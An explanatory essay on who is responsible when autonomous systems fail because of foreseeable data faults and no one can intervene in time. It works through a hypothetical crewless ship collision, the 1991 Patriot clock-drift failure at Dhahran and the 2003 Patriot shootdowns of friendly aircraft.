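# Operators' responsibility for known data failures in autonomous systems that no one can stop in time

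## Data failures, intervention time and what an operator can foresee

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that collects data about its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for a person to approve each step. Examples include air defence batteries, driverless taxis, crewless ships and software agents that handle office email. Their data sometimes go wrong, and people often know in advance roughly how. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers therefore ask what those who deploy such a system owe the people it may hurt. The question is hardest when harm happens too fast for anyone to intervene, because every safeguard must then be in place before the system starts.

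In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) imagine such a case at sea. A person on shore is controlling a crewless cargo ship and sees that it will hit a crewed vessel unless it changes course. The radio link fails before they can send the command, and the ship's systems detect the loss and take over. It is raining heavily and salt coats the camera lenses. The collision-avoidance software combines data from cameras, radar, echo-sounders and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), but it cannot classify the obstacle in time. The ship holds its course, and several seafarers on the other vessel die.

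Porter and colleagues call salt on a ship's cameras a foreseeable condition, but no one could have foreseen the date of the collision. What each party could have done depended on its role. The *operator* is the organisation, commander or company that decides to use a system and sets the limits of that use; in the story, this is the ship's owner. The *user* is the person closest to the system while it runs, who would have to step in if it failed. Here that is the person on shore, whom Porter and colleagues call the "remote operator". The *developer* designs, builds and updates the system, a role that the shipbuilder and its software supplier share.

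### How data go wrong

Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), writes that a military system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developer used to build and test it. War interferes with all four requirements. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a digest of the institute's research, list the most common faults: incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and a mismatch between development data and deployment data.

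Data are incomplete when something the system needs never reaches it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, records an example from public health in which importing Covid-19 test results into an Excel file silently cut off everything after 65,536 records. In war, the missing information may be that a person is present. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel considers a weapon meant to attack only other machines, which may target the people inside a building if it collects incomplete data about that building.

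Low-quality data arrive in poor condition, like the images from the salted cameras. Popular Science describes a camera that was trained in the desert glare of a missile range and then misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning.

Incorrect data can look clean. SCSC lists an accident in the Baltic Sea involving the container ship *Annabella*. Software had planned the ship's loading from the wrong container specifications. Data are false when someone has deliberately tampered with them. Popular Science recounts that researchers once stuck tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. The difference matters to an operator because an adversary can time false data to do the most damage, whereas mistakes occur by chance.

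A model can become mismatched to the conditions it is used in even when every sensor works, because the world changes after the model is developed. Engineers call this data drift or model drift. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms, so that software trained to recognise combatants by the old ones begins to misclassify them. The longer a conflict lasts, the more its conditions may differ from those the system was trained on.

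These faults overlap. The developer of the hypothetical ship had trained its network to cope with one degraded sensor, within a certain range. Poor maintenance pushed the images beyond that range, and the other vessel may also have been lying at an odd angle or half behind a wave. The images were then poor enough that they no longer matched the training data, so the owner's neglect of the lenses and the developer's choice of training images both contributed to the same failure.

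### Knowing the kind of failure without knowing the date

Holland Michel's central claim is that autonomous systems are liable to failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because a battlefield always varies more than the limited data a developer uses to build and test a system. More testing narrows this gap but does not close it. Spazian and colleagues warn that tests cannot necessarily cover every problem a complex system may meet in a complex environment, and that added safeguards can bring their own risks. A backup may make the system more complicated or encourage automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

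*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment that shows how a fault can survive testing. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues trained a software agent under disturbances chosen to make it fail, instead of the usual random ones. These disturbances exposed failures that random noise would almost never have revealed. A developer who tests only with random noise may therefore release a system that performs very well in tests despite having a catastrophic weakness.

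A failure can be "impossible to anticipate" because no one knows that this kind of failure can happen, or because no one knows when and where it will happen next. A *known failure mode* is a kind of failure that people have already seen or predicted, and a *failure instance* is a single occurrence of it. Popular Science reports that in October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting algorithm in a video, in which it marked a tree and a person walking across a car park as identical targets. Anyone who saw the video knew of that failure mode and could tell soldiers to watch for it, or forbid the system's use near trees, without knowing when the next instance would occur. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people, an error that never appeared in testing. Soldiers would have no reason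 to doubt that system until the shooting was over.

At the report's launch, UNIDIR (2021) quoted Holland Michel as saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That fits the radiator case but is too sweeping for the tree case, where the kind of failure was foreseeable and only the instance was not. Much of what an operator can reasonably do depends on whether the kind of failure is foreseeable.

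Spazian and colleagues identify a paradox about blame. If a military's reviews gave it no specific reason to expect a particular data fault, it could not reasonably be held to account for ignoring that fault. Yet all autonomous systems fail, and this may itself be a reason to expect harm, though whether such general knowledge creates a legal duty is a question for the law of war. The first half of the paradox favours operators that test little, because they will have few specific reasons to expect any fault.

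The usual test of foreseeability offers some protection against this. Under that test, a failure is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the operator's position would have expected it from the information available at the time, including anything the operator could have learned by asking. Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, observes that many supposed unknowns were knowable. Investigators of space shuttle disasters and train derailments commonly find that somebody working on the project had the key knowledge, but it never reached the people in charge.

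*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require developers to pass that knowledge to buyers in a standard document before any military AI contract is awarded. The document would list known failure modes, appropriate uses and the system's training data. ARI calls brittleness and opacity design problems and "not operator problems", but by operator it means the person at the controls. An organisation that buys a system after receiving this document, however, can no longer claim to be surprised by a failure listed there. Buyers can also learn about likely failures from other industries. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expects weapons to inherit the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and latent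 failure modes, which appear only under certain conditions.

### Whether anyone can step in

Foresight would matter less if a person could always catch the failure as it happened. *Intervention time* is the time between the first sign of a failure that a person could notice and the harm. Within it the user has to do several things in succession, so rescue is possible only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ intervention time.

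The time needed to act includes the delay before a command takes effect, such as the time a ship takes to turn. Intervention time starts at the first noticeable sign of a failure, so a failure that gives no sign leaves no time to intervene, however slowly the harm develops. In Popular Science, Holland Michel gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports, because of bad or falsified data, that an area probably holds no civilians. The soldiers relying on the report would not know it was faulty, and they might have no time to check it in a fast-moving fight.

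According to Williams and Yampolskiy, timely intervention depends on the delay between the machine's output and its effect, how much of the system's state people can observe, how much attention they pay, and whether they can correct a fault they have found. They ask for the delay only to an order of magnitude (seconds, minutes or hours). In automated stock trading, the delay is so short that a system that appears normal can fail catastrophically before anyone realises that something is wrong. As automation increases, people pay less attention and understand the system less well, so they are slower to intervene on the rare occasions when it fails.

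Even when the warning sign is plain, an operator can run out of time while deciding what to do. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) models person and machine as two parallel loops, each observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. In its worked example, a hypothetical program that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings may produce advice that a controller cannot understand quickly enough. After a few such episodes, the controller may stop supervising the program in any useful sense, either by ignoring it altogether or by accepting its advice without understanding it.

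ARI similarly argues that a person controlling a weapon can become a rubber stamp without at least a few seconds to think. It proposes a minimum time for human decisions, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion is understandable, because there may be no time to deliberate before an incoming missile hits. But it removes the guarantee from the systems whose users have the least time, so those systems need some other protection.

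In the imaginary ship example, the inequality fails for a different reason for each of the people involved. The user on shore noticed the danger and knew what to do, but could not act because the link was down. The crew of the other vessel could act but noticed the danger too late. They expected the crewless ship to follow the collision regulations, and the radio-based tracking system gave them its position, course and speed but not its intentions. By the time they understood that it would not turn, they had no room left to get out of the way.

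### A simple model of expected harm

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents (1984) holds that complex, tightly connected systems will inevitably have accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a sharp reply from Samir Shrivastava and colleagues: "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", since the accident may take far longer to arrive than the system will be in service. The same reply applies to known unknowns. That a failure will come one day tells an operator little without some idea of how often. A simple formula, an illustration with invented numbers, makes the point easier to handle:

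expected harm = n × p × (1 − q) × h

Here *n* is the number of uses, *p* the chance of a failure in each use, *q* the chance that a person stops a failure in time once it has begun, and *h* the harm from each unstopped failure. In this example, *p* is 0.5% and *h* is one unit of harm.

| Uses (n) | Chance of rescue (q) | Expected harmful failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 63% |
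| 200 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 63% |

The final column assumes that failures occur independently. It shows that the total number of failures can be fairly predictable even when individual failures are not. An operator who plans 200 unsupervised uses should expect about one harmful failure but cannot tell which use it will be. The bottom row shows that if a supervisor stops nine failures in ten and the operator then increases the number of uses tenfold, the expected number of harmful failures returns to its original level.

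Where *q* is zero, the operator can reduce only *n*, *p* and *h*, and must do so beforehand. The ship's owner could lower *n* by permitting autonomous mode on fewer voyages. Cleaning the lenses would lower *p*, as would a rule that keeps the ship in port when spray and rain exceed what the developer tested. Slowing the ship or routing it away from crewed traffic would lower *h*, and a slower ship also gives the other crew longer to react. *Limits of use* are restrictions fixed in advance on where, when, for how long, against what and how often a system may act. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, similarly argues that unreliability affects how, when and where an armed force may use such weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about all of them.

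An operator can easily enter the wrong value for *q*. Suppose the ship's radio link works 90% of the time, and the ship goes into autonomous mode only when the link drops. Every failure of the autonomous software then happens while the person on shore is cut off, so the correct value is zero, and the expected number of harmful failures over 200 autonomous runs is one. An operator who entered 0.9 because the link works 90% of the time would expect only 0.1.

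An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures cluster. Suppose that 200 vehicles each make one trip a day. If each fails independently with a chance of 0.5%, the fleet averages one failure a day. Now suppose that all of them run the same software with the same fault, and that a rare condition triggers it in all 200 at once on 0.5% of days. The average is still one failure a day, but the whole fleet fails together on an average of one day in 200 and has no failures on the other days.

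A clean record is weak evidence that such a fleet is safe, because the fleet has a 61% chance of getting through its first hundred days without any failure. If the faults were independent, a hundred clean days would be almost impossible. Intervention is also harder, because staff who can stop one vehicle cannot stop 200 in the same minute. An operator can limit how bad the worst day can be by capping how many vehicles run at once. Running different software on different vehicles would also spread the risk, but could make them harder to coordinate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that armed drones with different algorithms may perceive a scene differently and fail to agree on what to do (CNAS, 2025).

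### Four senses of responsibility

The formula shows what an operator could have changed, but not who must answer for the failure to change it. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four meanings of "responsible" that people tend to confuse when they argue about accidents.

*Causal* responsibility is the widest kind. A person or thing is causally responsible for an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for that outcome. The broken link, the rain, the unwashed lenses and the shipbuilder's decision to accept the software as safe all qualify, so being a cause is not enough to single anyone out for blame.

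*Role* responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The software has a task, to avoid collisions, but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor, on this account, a moral agent. The owner has a duty to have the cameras inspected and maintained. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, suit its context, be within its holder's power and not conflict with their other duties. They give the example of an unrealistic demand, expecting a person to take over a self-driving vehicle instantly. An operator who relies on a supervisor must therefore compare the time the supervisor needs to intervene with the time available.

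*Legal* liability requires more than holding a role. To prove negligence in common law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A crime generally requires a guilty state of mind as well as the act. In the story, a lawyer wins a product liability claim against the shipbuilder, but Porter and colleagues note that claimants may prefer to pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because tracing a neural network's omission back to a person is much harder. Liability can therefore fall on the party against whom a case is easiest to prove. The owner might also face prosecution under British regulations for the ship's breach of the collision rules. That offence requires no guilty mind, but the owner has a defence if it took "all reasonable precautions".

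A person or institution is *morally* responsible for a harm only if they were a cause of it, had a practical choice not to be, and could foresee the consequences reasonably well. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. The user on shore had no such choice, since no command could reach the ship. They might still have had another way to warn the other crew, and if they neglected it, they would be responsible for that omission.

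Porter and colleagues insist on such detail because people tend to blame the nearest human. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Its legal counterpart is the "liability sink", the person who is easiest to sue.

The shipbuilder could have refused to approve the software. No such network classifies every obstacle correctly, but Porter and colleagues leave open whether the builder could have foreseen that this weakness was serious enough to cause a death. They think the owner probably could have foreseen that badly maintained cameras raise the risk of a collision in autonomous mode. If the owner also had a practical way to keep the lenses clean, it meets the conditions of choice and foresight, even though it could not have known on which voyage the link would drop.

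## The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991: a known clock error

The US Army had a real failure of the kind imagined in the crewless ship thought experiment during the 1991 Gulf War. At 8:32 pm on 25 February, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that served as an American barracks. The US Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* reports that the strike killed 28 soldiers and injured about 100, more combat casualties than any other incident of the operation. Thirteen of the dead belonged to a reserve water purification unit (Kozaryn, 2001).

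The Patriot is a mobile air defence system with a radar, a control computer and launchers for interceptor missiles. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting Dhahran Air Base, never fired at the incoming Scud missile. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated why. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer had been running continuously for over 100 hours, and a timing error that grew the longer it ran made the radar look in the wrong place.

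The operator was the Army command that positioned the batteries and could limit how long they ran. The users were Alpha Battery's crew. The developers were the contractor Raytheon, which built the system, and the Army's own Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software.

### Why the radar needs an exact clock

A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next:

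predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

The computer then processes only the radar echoes from a zone around that prediction, called the *range gate*. If an object is inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and the battery can engage it. If the gate is empty, the computer discards the detection as false. A check like this is necessary because firing at the wrong object can also kill. Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. But a Scud travels about two kilometres a second, so an error of a hundredth of a second moves the gate by about 20 metres.

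The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, a number that binary notation cannot express exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100…, go on forever. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. In the reconstruction that the computer scientist Robert Skeel published in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, this left 23 digits after the binary point:

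stored value = 838,860 / 2²³ ≈ 0.099999905

Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds, or roughly one part in a million. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the loss grew to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO converted the clock error into distance. The last column of the table below scales an Israeli measurement, a 20% shift after eight hours, in proportion to running time.

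| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as share of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Project Office officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. By the time of the attack, Alpha Battery's shift was five times that size.

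The distances are less certain than the clock errors. They imply a Scud speed of 2,000 metres a second, but GAO's own text gives about 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. In *The Israeli Experience Operating Patriot in the Gulf War*, the Israeli defence analyst Pedatzur (1992) puts the speed at about 2,100 metres a second at an altitude of 12 kilometres, which would make the shift about 720 metres. The 20-hour limit does not depend on the speed, because it comes from the measured percentage.

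### Two versions of the same time

Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone could not explain the failure. The prediction uses the time between two radar pulses, and if the software converts both times with the same inaccuracy, subtracting one from the other cancels nearly all of the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels two millimetres.

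Skeel found the explanation in the software's history. Programmers had written the original code some 20 years earlier and modified it several times during the Gulf conflict to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a more accurate way of converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The software then subtracted a crude time for one pulse from an accurate time for another:

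error if both times are crude = 2⁻²⁰ × time between pulses

error if only the earlier time is crude = 2⁻²⁰ × time since start-up

After 100 hours, the mixed calculation made the elapsed time 0.34 seconds too long. The improvement would have been harmless if the programmers had applied it everywhere or not at all.

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, questions why the calculation used time since start-up at all. Ladkin credits Martyn Thomas with observing that a clock that restarted with each radar scan would have been enough. With such a clock, the crude conversion would have done no damage.

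### From the Israeli data to the strike

The Army learned of the drift from Israel, where commanders had attached portable data recorders to their Patriots. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against the portable ones because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown. The fear had some basis, as Saǧlam (2016) reports in *Deadly Round-Off Error* that a malfunction had appeared right after someone plugged one in. But the decision left the Army dependent on Israeli data to discover the fault.

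On 11 February 1991 the Project Office received the Israeli data. Its officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and corrected the software, releasing the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The message did not define "very long". The officials told GAO that they had presumed no one would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and so saw no need for more detailed guidance.

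According to Saǧlam, the corrected software left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority and reached Riyadh the next day. It arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

The Seattle Times' earlier article, *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), reported instead that technicians sent no alert to crews in the field because they considered the problem minor. It drew on Army documents obtained by the Associated Press. GAO's later account is probably right that a message went out, since it is more detailed and GAO checked it with the officials involved. Neither account mentions an instruction to restart the computer.

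Alpha Battery had been running since the afternoon of 21 February, a hundred hours before the strike and the same day as the vague message. If the 20-hour limit is right, the battery lost its ability to track Scuds around midday on 22 February and did not regain it for more than three days.

### What the crew could have done

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and removed the error by setting the clock back to zero. Pedatzur says that a Patriot radar picks up an incoming missile at about 90 kilometres, which leaves some 43 seconds before impact at 2,100 metres a second. Even a crew that diagnosed the fault instantly could not have restarted the computer in time.

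In practice they had less time than that. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion that included Alpha Battery, was watching a monitor in a bunker. The Seattle Times reports that he grew worried when the Scud was about 20 miles from the air base and Alpha's radar was not tracking it. At that distance, the Scud was about 15 seconds from impact.

Saǧlam writes that the crew were expecting the missile, because a unit further forward had tracked it, but saw no sign of it on their screens. This earlier notice might have left time for a restart, but turning off the radar with a missile on its way would have looked reckless to anyone who did not know about the clock. More control over firing would not have helped the crew either. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how Patriot units switched during the war from automatic firing to a manual mode in which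 soldiers decided when to fire. Even in manual mode, a soldier still needs a target that the computer can track.

The battery's crew knew how long the computer had been running. If the message of 21 February reached them, they could have asked what "very long" meant or restarted the computer as a precaution. But they had no figures for the drift, and nothing on their screens showed it. They saw no clear sign of the danger in combat either. The Department of Defense records two Scuds fired towards Dhahran early on 23 February, when Alpha Battery was probably already past the limit. One was on a harmless course and the other broke up in flight, so a lack of interceptions would not have seemed strange.

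The crew also had a reason to keep the battery running. The only other Patriot battery within range of the Scud on 25 February was out of action. A crew that knows of no defect will naturally think it safer to run continuously than to leave a deliberate gap in cover. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* found no fault with the troops who operated the system.

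### What a usable warning would have said

The Project Office was in a much better position than the crew. It knew that the gate shifted by 20% in eight hours and that the shift was proportional to time. It also employed the people who could say how large a shift the system would tolerate. The remaining calculation is short:

8 hours × 50% / 20% = 20 hours

GAO found that Army officials never used the Israeli data to work out how long the battery could run before it became ineffective. The failure was far more predictable than most data failures, because the battery would miss almost any Scud that arrived after the twentieth hour of continuous operation, and only the timing of Iraq's launch was uncertain.

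A warning is useful only if it states a threshold and an action. This one did not define "very long run times", so each reader had to guess. Officials in Huntsville thought eight hours was already atypical, while a crew on constant alert might not have thought four days excessive. The message also gave users no action to take except waiting for new software. It could have told them to restart at least every eight hours, to stagger restarts so that neighbouring batteries were not off at the same time, and to expect no tracking of Scuds after 20 hours.

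Restarting every eight hours would have been cautious, because the drift Israel measured after eight hours was well short of the limit. Saǧlam suggests that the computer could force a restart at 15 hours, with a warning to the crew two hours before, but adds that the Army would first have to test whether smaller shifts also hurt performance. In the expected-harm model, a restart brings *p*, the chance of failure, back down with little downtime. Twelve restarts in 100 hours would have put the battery out of action for at most 18 minutes. Without them, it spent about 80 hours unable to track a Scud. Installing the corrected software meant shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours.

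A restart would have given Alpha Battery a chance of stopping the Scud, but probably not a good one. The House committee concluded that there was a strong case for hits on only 9% of the Scud warheads that Patriots engaged. The Army had high confidence in hits on 25%. The failure to engage was avoidable, but a restart might not have saved the 28 soldiers. The Army's investigators called the software fault the most likely explanation for the failure but said that no one would ever know for sure. Recorded data might have settled the question.

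### Whether the Army's assumption was reasonable

In the Army's defence, its engineers had designed the Patriot to protect Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to operate for only a few hours at one location to avoid detection. After four hours, even the mixed calculation would have shifted the gate for an aircraft at that speed by about nine metres, too little to matter much. The Seattle Times reports that crews usually did shut their computers off briefly after several hours, so the officials had some basis for their belief about short running times.

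This is a good defence of the original designers, who had no reason to use scarce computing power to handle a 100-hour run, but a weaker one of the people who adapted and deployed the system in 1991. The Army had placed its batteries in permanent positions to guard airfields, ports and cities, which removed the main reason for frequent shutdowns. The mixed conversion also came from the wartime changes, not the 1970s design.

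After 11 February the assumption was even harder to defend, because the Israeli data came from a battery that had run for eight hours. Officials treated that battery as an exception, although they could have asked the other crews how long their batteries had been running. The Army had deployed only a few dozen batteries and was already in contact with them about software. Judged by what a reasonable person could have learned by asking, the failure was foreseeable, and responsibility lies mainly with the Project Office and the commanders above the battery.

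The Seattle Times reports that the Army's public statement of 5 June 1991 did not mention that a brief shutdown might have prevented the failure. Army investigators described the fault as previously unknown, although Army technicians had identified it two weeks before the attack.

Ladkin points out that GAO does not say whether the Patriot's requirements ever specified a maximum running time. If they did not, the designers' assumption that a battery would run for only a few hours at each site was never a limit that a commander could knowingly exceed. A written limit would have given the Army a reason to test longer runs before it moved the batteries into permanent positions. The Army ran an endurance test only after the strike.

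## Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The failure was the opposite of the one at Dhahran in 1991, when a clock error kept a Patriot battery from firing at a real missile.

A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only after a person authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The users in both incidents were the soldiers in the batteries' control vans and the battalion officers who directed them. The operators were the Army commands that deployed the batteries and the coalition commanders who set the rules for firing.

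### The Tornado, the F/A-18 and the F-16

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. A nearby Patriot crew, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them on their screen. The battery challenged the object electronically and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. The two men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

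*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a detailed account of the second shootdown. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led an Army study of the human errors behind the shootdowns. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look at each target. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready status.

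Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near its target's predicted position. The seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

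In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) had described the F/A-18 more simply, as an aircraft the system misclassified as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for prevention because better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might save a misclassified aircraft but would not help one that happens to be near a phantom.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts a third incident, in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The pilot, too, acted in self-defence, having mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

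### Why a friendly aircraft looked like a missile

Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and a few other characteristics. Its programmers had set very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its own base met them. The British board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The mismatch between development data and conditions of use was unusual because the developers had prepared for too many threats.

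A separate safeguard, *identification friend or foe* (IFF), should have caught the error. IFF sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and the Tornado also carried the encrypted Mode 4. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during its mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, a fault that the cockpit did not always display, so the crew did not know that their IFF was not replying. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault either.

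The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. It is doubtful that they would have saved this crew, since a power failure may have disabled both modes.

A friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment does not reply to an IFF challenge, and neither does an enemy missile. The Patriot's computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so one failed component both removed the Tornado's protection and strengthened the case for shooting it down.

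The crew could have corrected this with information from other radars, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that a computer made the decisions. The board thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with faulty IFF.

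The Defense Science Board found the same weakness throughout the coalition's air defences. People assumed that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships routinely shared their tracks, but the links and the software for matching one radar's tracks with another's were "simply not there". Planners had also set aircraft return routes without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the directions in which they could fire.

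### Seconds to decide, and little to check

The two main accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and Hawley gives less than ten seconds. Neither specifies when that time starts. The Ministry's figure is hard to dismiss because the British board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder, but Hawley's team had read the US investigations.

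The crew had ten seconds, which was too short to send a question to battalion headquarters through the relay and get an answer, though a minute might just have been enough. Their other check, the IFF challenge, could not reveal the computer's mistake, because the computer had already used the missing reply as evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

The crew could also have waited. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a short delay might have saved the aircraft. But the crew saw what appeared to be an approaching missile, and they had been trained to act rather than wait.

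The tactical director had one more opportunity to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, since a crew can abort a Patriot missile in flight. A US Army board of inquiry decided that the evidence available at the time justified aborting it. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the people who launched the missile knew they had engaged an aircraft. They believed they were firing at a ballistic missile, and the launch itself had surprised them.

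### What people knew before the war

Most of the faults were known failure modes, although different people knew about different ones.

| Fault | Evidence before the shootdown | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot misclassifies aircraft | Errors in a series of operational tests | Testers and developers; the information did not reach crew training |
| Mode 4 IFF performs poorly | Failures in many training exercises | People across the armed services, but nobody secured a lasting fix |
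| Missing Mode 1 codes and data links | Plain once the battery deployed | The battery and, presumably, its headquarters |
| Tornado's IFF can fail without a warning | None that the British board mentions | Apparently nobody |
| "Ready" means "fire" in automatic mode | It followed from how the mode worked | Anyone who knew the mode and remembered it under pressure |

The misclassification problem had the longest history. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix it, and warnings about it never made it into operator training or tactical procedures. Hawley leaves open whether the Army's air defence units never heard the warnings or heard them and did little. Testers had assumed, without testing it, that crews would compensate for the computer's known mistakes. In the expected-harm model, this amounts to assuming a high value for *q*, the chance that a person stops a failure in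 time, without measuring it.

There had been warnings about the automatic mode too. Patriot's developers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles share the sky and mistakes are far more likely. Early research to which Hawley contributed suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army advised against using it when Patriot was first fielded in 1984. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Soldiers returned with anecdotes of near misses on friendly aircraft.

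In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, and tried without success to persuade system and training developers. After the shootdowns, a senior warrant officer from the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. That overstates it, because the paper was a general warning about people and automation and could hardly have predicted a failed power supply. The tests and exercises are stronger evidence because they exposed the specific weaknesses.

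The Defense Science Board said it "remains puzzled" that the poor performance of Mode 4 had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. One explanation is that no single operator was responsible for fixing it. An IFF check depends on equipment and up-to-date codes in both the aircraft and the battery, and different services and countries managed these.

### Automation bias and the training behind it

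*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt. People who trust a system watch it less closely, and when they have to make a decision, they tend to follow its recommendation without weighing other evidence. Hawley considers this bias a major contributor to the shootdowns.

Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 gave the Army's air defence units great confidence in the system, even though a House committee had found strong evidence of only a few hits. By 2003, units taught their crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills. The Army was also using less experienced crews than in 1991 and training them for less time. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

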